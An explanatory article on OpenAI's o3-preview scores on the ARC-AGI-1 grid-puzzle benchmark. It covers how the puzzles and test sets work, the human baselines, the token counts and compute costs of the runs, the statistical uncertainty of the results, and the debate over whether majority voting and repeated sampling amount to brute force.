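# OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI reasoning test: scores, costs and the dispute over what they showed

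## The ARC-AGI puzzles and the scores before o3

ARC-AGI tests the reasoning of AI systems with small puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few worked examples of a hidden rule, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, then at Google, published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Those original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1, because a harder set followed in 2025.

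In December 2024 OpenAI previewed its o3 model, which scored 75.7 percent on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5 percent when given far more computing power. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, had scored 5 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called the result a genuine breakthrough. Other researchers asked whether the model had reached its answers by reasoning, by using a huge amount of computing, or because it had been trained on similar puzzles.

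### How a puzzle works

ARC Prize is the nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024 to run competitions on the test. A toy puzzle in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* uses grids of two cells by two. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the background:

```
        Example 1    Example 2    Example 3    Test

Input   1 0          0 0          0 0          0 0
        0 0          4 0          6 0          0 8

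Output  1 1          4 4          6 6          ? ?
        1 1          4 4          6 6          ? ?
```

One cell has a colour, and the output fills the whole grid with that colour, so the answer is a grid of four 8s. Even in this puzzle, a solver could infer the wrong rule, because the coloured cell is in the left-hand column in all three examples but on the right in the test. The rule "spread the colour of the left column" would fit every example and still give the wrong answer on the test.

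The real puzzles are bigger, with an average of 3.3 example pairs each, ten possible colours, and grids from 1x1 to 30x30 cells, with a median of about 9x10 (Chollet, 2019, *On the Measure of Intelligence*). In one puzzle, the solver has to complete a symmetrical pattern. In others, the solver has to draw a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle or pick out the shape that appears most often. The solver builds the output grid from scratch, including choosing its size, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

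Chollet originally allowed three attempts. The standard is now two, with no partial credit, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles. Melanie Mitchell, a Santa Fe Institute professor who has built puzzles of the same kind, points out in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that a few puzzles have more than one test grid, so a score on 100 puzzles isn't always a whole number.

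A person sees the grids as pictures. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, normally gets them as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour, as Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) describes. The model writes its answer the same way. Under ARC Prize's current testing policy, it must do this directly, without running code or using other tools. A full 30x30 grid is 900 digits, and two cells that touch vertically in the picture are about thirty digits apart in the text. Chollet did not intend to test eyesight, so text is a fair way to pose the puzzle, although reading it is different from looking at the grid.

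### What Chollet wanted to measure

The puzzles came out of an argument about what intelligence is. When a person plays chess well, we can safely infer a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its developers may have written the knowledge in by hand or supplied an unlimited number of practice games. In Chollet's view, either method lets them "buy" skill without making the system any better at handling something new.

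He therefore separated skill from intelligence, and defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Under this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they didn't know about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. His formal version uses algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how long a program has to be to produce a given result. A system scores higher when the test differs a lot from the practice, and lower the more prior knowledge and experience it used. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse the rules they infer, treats a puzzle's example pairs as the experience and its rule as the skill.

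If prior knowledge counts against a solver, a fair comparison between people and machines has to hold it roughly equal. Chollet borrowed a list from developmental psychology known as core knowledge, the assumptions about the world that humans seem to have from birth. These are that objects hold together, persist, and affect each other by contact; that some things act towards goals; that small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted; and that space has distances, directions, and an inside and an outside. The puzzles assume only these ideas, so they contain no words, arrows or pictures of cats. An arrow, for example, would help only a solver that had learned what arrows mean.

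The 2019 definition counts knowledge and practice against a system, and treats efficient use of computing as a possible refinement. On that definition alone, a solver may use enormous amounts of computing on a puzzle it has never seen. Mitchell gives efficiency more weight and lists it among the assumptions that made the test interesting to her.

### The four sets and the spending limits

Chollet made the puzzles by hand. They now fall into four sets.

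| Set | Puzzles | Access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | Public | Learning the format and the core-knowledge ideas; mostly easier puzzles |
| Public evaluation | 400 | Public | Checking a solver during development |
| Semi-private | 100 | Unpublished, but sent to the companies whose models ARC Prize tests | Testing models that run on a company's servers |
| Private | 100 | A few trusted people | Scoring the competition |

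ARC Prize created the semi-private set in 2024 to test commercial models. Testing GPT-4o means sending the puzzles to OpenAI, so ARC Prize used a separate set to keep the private puzzles private. It now requires companies to agree not to keep the data, and acknowledges that some leakage over time is possible. The public puzzles are far more exposed because they are posted with their solutions on GitHub, a code-sharing site that many language models train on. A high score on them could therefore be partly due to memorization.

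ARC Prize had meant the evaluation sets to be equally hard, but they turned out not to be, so an ARC-AGI-1 percentage means little unless the reader knows which set it comes from. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won the first ARC competition in 2020 solved 39 percent of the public evaluation set and only 17 percent of the semi-private one. The gap is too wide to be luck, and the program was not a language model, so it could not have memorized answers from web text. Either its author had fitted it to the public puzzles or those puzzles are easier. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* says that drops of 10 to 20 percent between public and hidden puzzles are common, though only 13 of the 66 papers it covers report both scores.

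The rules on computing differed as well. The 2024 competition ran on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests, and used the private set. Entries had 12 hours on a single P100, an ageing Nvidia graphics processor, with no internet access. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) estimated in *ARC Prize 2024* that this computing was worth about $10. The competition offered a grand prize of $600,000 to anyone who reached 85 percent and published the code.

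The public leaderboard offered no prize money and allowed internet access and commercial models. Entrants could spend up to $10,000 running their systems on 500 puzzles, the 400 public evaluation puzzles and the 100 semi-private ones. That is $20 a puzzle, compared with roughly ten cents on Kaggle. ARC Prize wanted limits because a solver with unlimited computing could solve the puzzles by exhaustive search.

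### How well people do

The two human scores that writers most often compare with o3's are more than thirty points apart. The lower one, an average of 64.2 percent of puzzles solved, comes from *H-ARC* (2024), in which LeGris, Vong and colleagues tested about 950 people on the public evaluation set. They recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person got five puzzles at random, so about ten people tried each puzzle. People had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right.

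The same people averaged 47.8 percent after one attempt and 60.2 percent after two, the number the rules allow AI systems. About a quarter of them left before finishing, which makes the average less certain. It would be 55.9 percent if they had failed every puzzle they skipped, and 68.9 percent if they had solved them all. Participants received $10, plus a possible $1 bonus for a correct solution. LeGris and colleagues describe the average as what a paid internet worker typically does at that rate, not as a measure of human ability. For 98.8 percent of the puzzles, at least one of the ten or so people who tried the puzzle solved it.

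The higher figure comes from the private set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people took it, scored 97 and 98 percent, and together solved every puzzle. The sample is very small, and the two saw different puzzles from the Mechanical Turk workers, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the people and how much from the puzzles. In 2024 people also cited a third figure, about 85 percent. It is based on the easier training set, where an earlier study had found 83.8 percent on 40 puzzles and LeGris and colleagues found 76.2 percent on all 400.

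Both of o3's scores fall between those of the crowd workers and those of the two testers, so whether they count as "human level" depends on which people o3 is compared with.

### From the first competition to o1

Kaggle hosted the first ARC competition in 2020. According to *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, the organisers were confident that no entry would solve even 20 of the 100 hidden puzzles, but the winner solved 21. ARC Prize's reports put the winning score at 20 percent. The winner, username icecuber, used a program that searched through combinations of grid operations.

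Language models did worse for years. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 2 percent in 2023 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, according to Knoop's list of scores, which Interconnects reproduces. These models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of a word, and companies bill by the token. GPT-4o answered a puzzle in about 20 seconds. Nearly all the computing behind that answer had gone into training the model, and very little was inference compute, the computing used to answer the question itself.

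OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI trained it, by rewarding successful attempts, to write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, and a longer one uses more inference compute. Another way to use more compute is to sample many complete attempts at a puzzle, each from the start, and then choose among the answers. Before o1's release, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had reached 43 percent with GPT-4o by sampling many programs.

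The preview of o1 did better than GPT-4o, but not spectacularly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 18 percent on the semi-private set, averaging 4.2 minutes per puzzle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic that was not trained to reason at length, scored 14 percent, averaging 0.3 minutes per puzzle. On the public evaluation set, both models scored 21 percent. The full version of o1 followed in December, and Knoop's list shows it scoring 32 percent on its high setting.

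That list makes the progress look a little smoother than it was, because it mixes scores from different puzzle sets. GPT-4o's 5 percent is from the semi-private set, and o1-preview's 21 percent is from the public one. Knoop also put o1 pro, a costlier version, at "~50%". But *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the harder puzzles, lists o1-pro at 23.3 percent on its low setting, so 32 percent is the safer figure for what OpenAI's released models could do before o3.

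| System | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber, 2020 Kaggle winner | 39% | 17% | about 21% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | – |
| o1-preview | 21% | 18% | – |
| the ARChitects, 2024 Kaggle winner | – | 56% | 53.5% |
| MindsAI, 2024 | – | – | 55.5% |

The commercial models have no private score because they cannot run on Kaggle's machines without the internet.

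The best results of 2024 came from specialists. The Kaggle competition drew 1,430 teams and raised the top private score from 33 to 55.5 percent, according to the winners' announcement from ARC Prize (2024). MindsAI scored the 55.5 percent but could not win because it did not publish its code. The ARChitects took first place with 53.5 percent, and nobody won the grand prize. On the public leaderboard, where the budget was about a thousand times larger, Jeremy Berman led with 53.6 percent on the semi-private set.

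Mitchell reports that all the winning programs used language models in some way. Some teams generated extra puzzles from the training set and trained a model on them. Some also made variations of each new puzzle's few examples and trained the model again on those before it answered. Mitchell was surprised that this worked so well, but a bit disappointed, because a solver was supposed to need almost no practice on the puzzles and these systems had trained extensively.

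Before o3, a system built specifically for the test had scored 56 percent on the semi-private puzzles, and OpenAI's general-purpose o1 had scored about 32 percent.

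## The December 2024 runs: 76 and 88 percent

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, in a livestream that ended twelve days of product announcements. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Mark Chen, its senior vice president of research, presented the model but did not release it. Outside safety researchers could apply to test a smaller version, o3-mini, and Altman said the full o3 would follow shortly after the end of January. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) noted that day that OpenAI had not explained how the model works.

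Chen went through o3's scores in coding, mathematics and science, then brought on Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize. Kamradt had Altman and Chen solve a puzzle each and announced two scores on the semi-private set, 75.7 percent and 87.5 percent. According to a machine transcript of the stream, Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, he presented the first as the new top score on the public leaderboard. He called the second a "capabilities demonstration", the result of asking o3 to "think longer".

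Kamradt also put human performance at about 85 percent and called passing it a major milestone. That figure comes from the easier training puzzles, so it is a poor comparison for scores on the semi-private set. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, his account of the stream, took Kamradt to mean that a model had beaten the top human result for the first time. In the transcript, Kamradt says only that human performance is "comparable" at 85 percent.

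### The four runs

ARC Prize writes that it tested o3 at two levels of compute "at OpenAI's direction", one with 6 samples (complete attempts) per puzzle and one with 1,024. A majority vote among the samples apparently decided the answer. ARC Prize ran both levels on the 100 semi-private puzzles and the 400 public evaluation puzzles.

| Set | Run | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Minutes per puzzle |
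|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | Low-compute | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| Semi-private (100) | High-compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| Public evaluation (400) | Low-compute | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | not given |
| Public evaluation (400) | High-compute | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | not given |

ARC Prize's table lists the low-compute run as "high efficiency" and the high-compute run as "low efficiency". ARC Prize now calls the December model o3-preview, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so people outside the company could not repeat the runs. ARC Prize did publish the prompt, the attempts and the results from its high-compute testing.

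### More attempts, not longer ones

Dividing the tokens by the number of samples gives the average length of one attempt:

```
Semi-private, low-compute     33.5 million / (100 x 6)       about 55,800 tokens
Semi-private, high-compute    5.7 billion / (100 x 1,024)    about 55,700 tokens
Public, low-compute           111 million / (400 x 6)        about 46,300 tokens
Public, high-compute          9.5 billion / (400 x 1,024)    about 23,200 tokens
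```

On the semi-private set, o3-preview's attempts averaged about 42,000 words, the length of a short novel, and this average was the same to within rounding whether the model made 6 attempts per puzzle or 1,024. The extra computing went into more attempts, so Kamradt's "think longer" is true only of the total length, which came to about 43 million words per puzzle in the high-compute run.

The difference matters because a model that writes a longer chain of thought can notice a mistake and go back, while separate samples can't help each other. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Melanie Mitchell understood the samples to be independent queries with the same prompt.

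OpenAI probably ran many samples at once, since the high-compute run used 170 times as many tokens but took only about 11 times as long. If all the samples for a puzzle ran at the same time, each one produced about 700 tokens a second in the low-compute run and about 67 in the high-compute run. The same model is unlikely to have been ten times faster in one run than in the other. The running times probably depend on how OpenAI spread the work over its machines, so they are a weak guide to how long o3-preview needed for a puzzle.

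On the public set, the low-compute attempts were somewhat shorter than on the semi-private set, which makes sense if the public puzzles are easier. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) later found that the released o3 tended to use more tokens on the puzzles it got wrong. But the average attempt in the high-compute run was half as long as in the low-compute run, and easier puzzles can't explain that because both runs used the same 400 puzzles. There is no explanation in ARC Prize's table.

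The high-compute run on the public set may have used 512 samples per puzzle rather than the 1,024 listed in the table. The average would then be about 46,400 tokens per sample, almost exactly the low-compute figure. The token total might also cover only half of the run, or the attempts might have been shorter. The published figures fit all three explanations. ARC Prize's statement that the high-compute run used roughly 172 times as much compute fits the semi-private set, where the token ratio is 170. On the public set the ratio is about 86.

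### What the extra attempts gained

Using 170 times as many tokens raised o3-preview's score on the semi-private set by 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. The share of puzzles it got wrong fell from 24.3 to 12.5 percent.

The gain on the public set was smaller, at 8.7 points, but the score there also had less room to rise. The error rate again fell by about half, from 17.2 to 8.5 percent. It is probably better to say that the extra attempts roughly halved the errors, since that fits both sets.

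The low-compute run used about 440,000 tokens for each semi-private puzzle it solved. The high-compute run solved twelve more puzzles but used a further 5.7 billion tokens, or about 480 million for each additional puzzle, roughly a thousand times as many. Some increase was to be expected, because the puzzles that the low-compute run had missed in six attempts were presumably harder.

### How precise a score on 100 puzzles is

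A different hundred puzzles of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for a proportion p on N puzzles is the square root of p(1 − p)/N. That is 4.3 percentage points for the 75.7 percent score and 3.3 for the 87.5 percent score. Both figures are approximate because the formula treats each puzzle as either right or wrong, but a few ARC puzzles have more than one test grid and can be partly right.

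The textbook next step is to go about two standard errors either side of the score and call the result a 95 percent interval. In simulated tests of 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. One alternative they recommend is the Wilson interval, which pulls the range slightly towards 50 percent. For the two o3-preview scores it gives:

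| Run on the semi-private set | Score | 95 percent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low-compute | 75.7% | 66% to 83% |
| High-compute | 87.5% | 80% to 93% |

The extra attempts almost certainly helped, even though the intervals overlap. Both runs used the same hundred puzzles, so a hard set would have lowered both scores. Bowyer and colleagues describe the right calculation for such paired results, which finds the standard error of the puzzle-by-puzzle differences between the runs. ARC Prize's table gives only totals, so an exact answer isn't possible. If the high-compute run solved everything the low-compute run had solved and about twelve puzzles more, the standard error of the gain is 3.2 points, and the true gain lies between 5 and 18 points. If it also failed a few puzzles that the low-compute run had solved, the range is wider. The gain per tenfold increase could therefore as easily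 be 3 or 8 points as 5.

The evidence for Kamradt's milestone is weaker. The high-compute score is 2.5 points above 85 percent, less than one standard error, so the test can't show that o3-preview would pass 85 percent in general on puzzles like those in the semi-private set.

The gap between the public and semi-private scores, 7.1 points in the low-compute runs and 4.0 in the high-compute runs, could also be due to chance, so it is not good evidence that the model had memorized published answers. Because the public puzzles are easier, ARC Prize's current policy treats scores on the two sets as being in good agreement if they are within 10 points of each other. The o3-preview scores meet that standard, but those of the program that won the 2020 competition, which were 22 points apart, would not.

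These calculations account for chance in which puzzles are in the set. A model that samples its answers can also score differently on the same puzzles from one run to the next, and ARC Prize reported only one score per setting. It still uses single runs without averaging. The low-compute run, with six votes per puzzle, was more subject to this variation than the run with 1,024. According to Willison, the chart on the livestream showed o1-preview at 13 percent, while ARC Prize had earlier reported 18 percent on the same set. The two tests may have differed in ways that nobody has described, but the five-point gap is a reason for caution when reading the other models' scores.

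Mitchell thought 100 puzzles were too few to support strong conclusions, and she asked for a larger hidden set. She is right about small differences, but the set is big enough to show the jump from o1 to o3. The best o1 score on the chart was 32 percent, 44 points below o3's low-compute run, and that gap is about seven standard errors of the difference.

### Two points on a curve

The livestream chart plotted scores against compute per puzzle, with five points for versions of o1 and two for o3. Extending a line through the two o3 points assumes that the relationship is linear, which the points can't show because a line fits any two points perfectly.

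Multiplying the compute by 170 again, to about 175,000 samples per puzzle, would raise the score to 99 percent if it gained the same number of points again, or to 94 percent if the errors halved again. The score would stay at 87.5 percent if o3-preview had already gained all it could from repeated attempts. The two runs fit each of these possibilities equally well. They also don't show how the score changed between 6 and 1,024 samples, and most of the gain may have come from the first fifty.

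Ryan Greenblatt had earlier measured how the accuracy of his GPT-4o system changed with the number of programs it wrote per puzzle, up to 2,048. ARC Prize reports that accuracy rose in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of that number, so each doubling added about the same number of points. His system could run each program on the worked examples and discard the ones that failed, so a single correct program among thousands could be enough. A majority vote has no such check, so a correct answer that turns up rarely will lose. Greenblatt's results are therefore a doubtful guide to how o3-preview's accuracy rose with more samples.

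The chart's horizontal axis was logarithmic too, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that this makes the rise in costs look gentler than it is. A straight line on such a chart means that compute must grow exponentially for the score to rise steadily. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the line can't stay straight forever, and Ord expects the full curve to be S-shaped, steepest in the middle and flat at both ends. If so, the 5 points per tenfold increase comes from a part of the curve that was already flattening, and the same increase in compute may well have added more points at lower scores.

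Ord's main complaint is that OpenAI never showed o3 and o1 at the same level of compute. The low-compute o3 run used more than ten times as much compute as o1 on its low setting, and the high-compute run used more than a thousand times as much. o1 could therefore have closed some of the gap if it had been given more compute. Ord concludes that the chart is only weak evidence of how much better o3 was, and that OpenAI presumably had an internal version that would settle the matter by showing both models at overlapping levels of compute.

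The complaint is fair, but the chart still gives some evidence of how much compute alone could explain. Moving o1 from its low to its medium setting raised its score from 25 to 31 percent, and the high setting added one more point. o1 could have reached 76 percent with more compute only if that flattening curve had turned sharply upwards. Ord himself thinks the o1 and o3 points probably lie on different trends. A better model is the likelier explanation for most of the jump, though o3-preview had also trained on ARC puzzles, and nobody had measured how much that helped.

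### Chollet's verdict

Chollet published his interpretation on ARC Prize's site the same day. He called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, "arguably approaching human-level performance in the ARC-AGI domain". He also wrote that people would have to update their intuitions about what AI can do.

In the years before o3, OpenAI had trained ever bigger models on more data, and the score had barely moved. Chollet reasoned that more of the same would not have reached 76 percent, so o3 had to contain a new idea. He thought o3 could combine pieces of knowledge into a new procedure while working on a puzzle, whereas the older models could only retrieve procedures they had already learned. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and Chollet said he was speculating about the mechanism.

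The low-compute run supports him better than the high-compute run does, because it scored 76 percent, against 88, with only six attempts per puzzle. But o3-preview differed from GPT-4o in several ways. It had been trained to write long chains of thought, it used far more compute on each puzzle, and it had been trained on ARC puzzles. The scores show that the combination worked, but not how much each difference contributed. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had not tested a version without the ARC training.

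Chollet was just as clear that o3 was not AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which roughly means an AI that can learn and do whatever a person can. He gave two reasons:

- **Easy failures.** o3 still failed on some very easy puzzles, which he took as a sign of fundamental differences from human intelligence. On the public set, about 34 of the 400 puzzles defeated even the high-compute run, and ARC Prize asked readers to help work out why.
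- **The next test.** Early trials suggested that o3 might score under 30 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, even with high compute, while a smart person with no training would score over 95 percent.

He also proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. No ARC-AGI-1 score could meet that standard. He called the benchmark a research tool and wrote that passing it was not the same as achieving AGI.

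Others went further. Mitchell reports that many people on social media were predicting that such systems would soon beat humans on most reasoning tasks.

### Why 88 percent won neither the prize nor a leaderboard place

o3-preview's 87.5 percent did not qualify for the grand prize, which required 85 percent on the private set, because o3-preview had taken the semi-private one. It could not have entered the contest, because it ran on OpenAI's servers and entries had no internet access. The rules for the following year's contest, *ARC Prize 2025*, list o3 among the systems that this condition excludes. OpenAI would also have had to publish its code, and it had not described how o3 worked. The 2024 contest had also already closed in November.

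o3-preview could qualify for ARC Prize's public leaderboard only if its running costs stayed within $10,000. The low-compute run met that limit, by ARC Prize's estimate at the time, and took first place, 22 points ahead of the previous leader. The high-compute run cost far more, and ARC Prize published its score as a demonstration of what the model could do without the limit. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page still says that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

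Chollet thought cheaper systems were also close to the prize-winning standard. In the same post, he reported that a large ensemble of programs from the Kaggle competition could score 81 percent on the private set. The best single entry had scored 55.5 percent, so the programs must have been solving quite different puzzles. Chollet took the combined score and o3's as a sign that ARC-AGI-1 was "saturating", meaning that scores were getting too close to the maximum to separate good systems from better ones.

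The 81 percent is not directly comparable with either o3 score, because it comes from a different set of 100 puzzles. The post also doesn't say how the ensemble chose among its members' answers. If the score counted a puzzle as solved whenever any one program solved it, a real entry would have done worse, since it would have had only two guesses to pick the right one from the programs' answers.

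## How o3 reached its answers, and whether that was brute force

ARC Prize published the number of samples o3-preview produced per puzzle, but not how OpenAI got one answer from the 6 or 1,024 samples. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Melanie Mitchell understood the method to be a majority vote, which returns the most common answer. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes Interconnects, interpreted the figures the same way. He cited a report that o1 pro picks the most common of several parallel answers, and noted that OpenAI's charts for o1 showed the result of a vote among 64 samples next to the single-attempt score. A vote fits the published figures, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it used one in the ARC-AGI runs.

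### How a vote settles a puzzle

A vote can find the right answer even when the model is usually wrong, because the right grid only has to turn up more often than any particular wrong one. Here are three invented puzzles:

| Share of samples with the right grid | Most common wrong grids | Expected votes out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | None above 1% | 307 right, about 10 for any wrong grid |
| 5% | None above 1% | 51 right, about 10 for any wrong grid |
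| 15% | 30% and 25% | 154 right, 307 and 256 for the two wrong grids |

Suppose the model's wrong answers all differ on the puzzle it gets right 30 percent of the time. With six samples, the right grid appears at least twice in 58 percent of cases, which makes it the most common answer. It appears once in another 30 percent, tied with five wrong grids, and not at all in the remaining 12 percent. The rules allow two guesses, so a system that picked two of the tied grids at random would solve the puzzle about 68 percent of the time overall. With 1,024 samples, it would almost never fail.

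The difference is larger for the puzzle the model gets right only one time in twenty. With six samples, the model would solve it about 11 percent of the time, and with 1,024 it would still solve it almost every time.

On the last puzzle, two wrong grids are each more common than the right one. With six samples, the right grid will sometimes be among the top two by chance. With 1,024, the chance of that is less than one in a million, so failure is practically certain. A bigger vote only shows more clearly which answers the model produces most often. The high-compute run solved about twelve more of the semi-private puzzles than the low-compute run, so the bigger vote must have corrected more answers than it made wrong.

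One commenter in *o3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, took the need for 1,024 samples as a sign of "brute-forcing". The commenter argued that if a hundred votes weren't enough, any single sample must have had a low chance of being right on the puzzles that only the high-compute run solved. That may be true of some of them, but OpenAI reported no run with a hundred samples, and a six-sample vote can easily miss a puzzle that the model gets right 30 percent of the time. The scores don't show whether the model's success rate on most of these puzzles was closer to 30 percent or to 5 percent.

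*RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides by Noam Brown (2026), reports that majority voting raised the score of Minerva, an earlier language model, from 33.6 to 50.3 percent on a set of mathematics problems, but that the gains flattened out before 100 samples. Brown, who works at OpenAI, also describes parallel sampling as faster than one longer chain of thought but a less efficient use of computing. If o3-preview behaved like Minerva, most of its 1,024 samples were wasted, and a system that stopped once one answer had a clear lead would have scored about the same with far less computing.

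### Tree search or a single model

OpenAI applied the vote to finished samples. A separate dispute, over how o3-preview produced each sample, began on the day of the announcement with two incompatible guesses.

In his post for ARC Prize, Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought in a way "perhaps not too dissimilar" to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero looks ahead by building a tree of possible moves. A neural network estimates which moves are promising and how good each position is, so the program mostly explores the better branches. In Chollet's version, the moves are steps of reasoning. The system would write several possible next steps, a second model would score them, and the system would extend the best ones and back out of dead ends. A finished chain of thought would be a kind of program, written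 in ordinary language, for turning the input grid into the output grid.

Lambert thought this was misguided but understandable, and said he had made the same mistake in his first post about o1. He wrote that o1 and o3 could be "just the forward passes from one language model". A forward pass is one run through the network, which produces the next token. On this account, the model writes one chain of thought from beginning to end, without a search tree or a second model, and it can abandon an idea halfway through because its training rewarded chains that recovered from mistakes.

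OpenAI's researchers have consistently given an account close to Lambert's. Nat McAleese called the o-series "just" large language models with reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. McAleese attributed o3's lead over o1 to more of that training.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gave a more detailed account two months later. It compares o3 with o1-ioi, a version of o1 that OpenAI had prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI's engineers built a selection process around o1-ioi that sampled 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups with a learned scoring function,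 and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. The system scored 213 points, below the roughly 360 needed for a gold medal.

With o3, OpenAI drew 1,024 samples per problem, the same number as in the high-compute ARC run, and submitted the 50 that had used the most computing. This scored 395.64 points. OpenAI concluded that o3's problem-solving strategies had emerged from reinforcement learning and that it no longer needed the hand-built selection process. These were programming tests on other versions of o3, and the selection rule was not a vote. Still, they show that when OpenAI wanted a high score from o3, it drew many complete samples and used a simple rule to choose among them.

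Repeated sampling alone can also explain the token counts. Chollet attributed the tens of millions of tokens that a single puzzle could take to search, but 1,024 samples of about 56,000 tokens each come to 57 million. Lambert had made the same argument from ARC Prize's cost estimate, before he saw the token counts. The estimate implied about 80 million tokens per puzzle, which no model could write as a single answer, and he thought this was why people had assumed some kind of search. Split among 1,024 samples, it came to about 78,000 tokens each, which he considered reasonable for one model.

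Each sample could have included a small tree search and still averaged 56,000 tokens, since twenty branches of 2,800 tokens add up to 56,000. But the average was nearly the same in both runs on the semi-private set, so OpenAI did not use the extra compute for a larger search within each sample.

There was also evidence that a model could reach o1's level without tree search. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (Hanley, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly, 2025) compares two efforts by other developers. One used the kind of search Chollet had described and got results similar to o1's. The other, by the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched o1 without explicit search, and DeepSeek reported that its attempt to add search had failed.

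Lambert's account is therefore more likely to be correct, but Chollet has not withdrawn his. ARC Prize revised the cost figures in Chollet's post as late as December 2025 and left the passage about tree search unchanged. Mitchell wrote the day after the announcement that she wasn't sure which of them was correct.

A single model can still do a kind of search as it writes. It can propose a rule, find that the rule fails on the second example, and try another. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion took the roughly 55,000 tokens per sample as a sign that o3 was still going through many hypotheses. So Chollet may have been right that o3 looks for a procedure that fits the examples, even if he was wrong about how it does so. The dispute over brute force depends mainly on how many possibilities the model tried and how it chose them.

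### Programs that certainly used brute force

The early ARC solvers are a useful comparison because nobody disputes how they worked. The winner of the 2020 Kaggle competition tried sequences of hand-written operations, such as rotating a shape or changing its colour, until it found some that turned the example inputs into the example outputs. *MADIL* (2025), a paper on a more efficient solver, lists this program and the winner of a 2022 contest as brute-force searches.

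The difficulty with this method is that the number of possible programs multiplies with each added step. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 programs of two steps, a million of three, 100 million of four and 10 billion of five. According to *MADIL*, such searches often stop at three or four steps. Most also use the example outputs only to score finished programs, not to decide what to try next.

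In its report on o1, ARC Prize wrote that brute-force search with "zero AI" could solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1. It estimated that beating the test this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. On its own, the 2020 winner had solved only about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) cites these solvers as a reminder that search can make up for weak learned knowledge. It adds that ARC Prize removed or redesigned puzzles that were too easy to solve by brute force when it prepared ARC-AGI-2.

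### The argument that o3 did the same

Pfister and Jud (2025) argue in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that o3 was a much more expensive version of the same approach. Both work at Lab42, the Davos institute that hosted the 2022 and 2023 ARC contests, so they had seen many solvers closely.

Pfister and Jud point out that every ARC rule is a combination of core-knowledge ideas, which a programmer can write down as a small, finite set of operations. The solver only has to find the right combination. It never has to work out what sort of problem it faces, which is often the hardest part of a real problem. Each puzzle also has exactly one correct output, and the examples come with their answers, so a solver can test rules on the examples before submitting anything and discard as many failures as its computing power allows. It can therefore succeed by making many poor guesses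 instead of a few good ones. Pfister and Jud call this "massive trialling" and say that o3 does it too.

They don't deny that this gets high scores, but they argue that it wouldn't work on most problems outside the test. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver can't try a thousand ways of taking a corner. A simulation can sometimes replace the real attempt, but only if somebody already understands the situation well enough to simulate it. They conclude that o3's score came from an effective search, made possible by knowledge and computing power, and not from intelligence.

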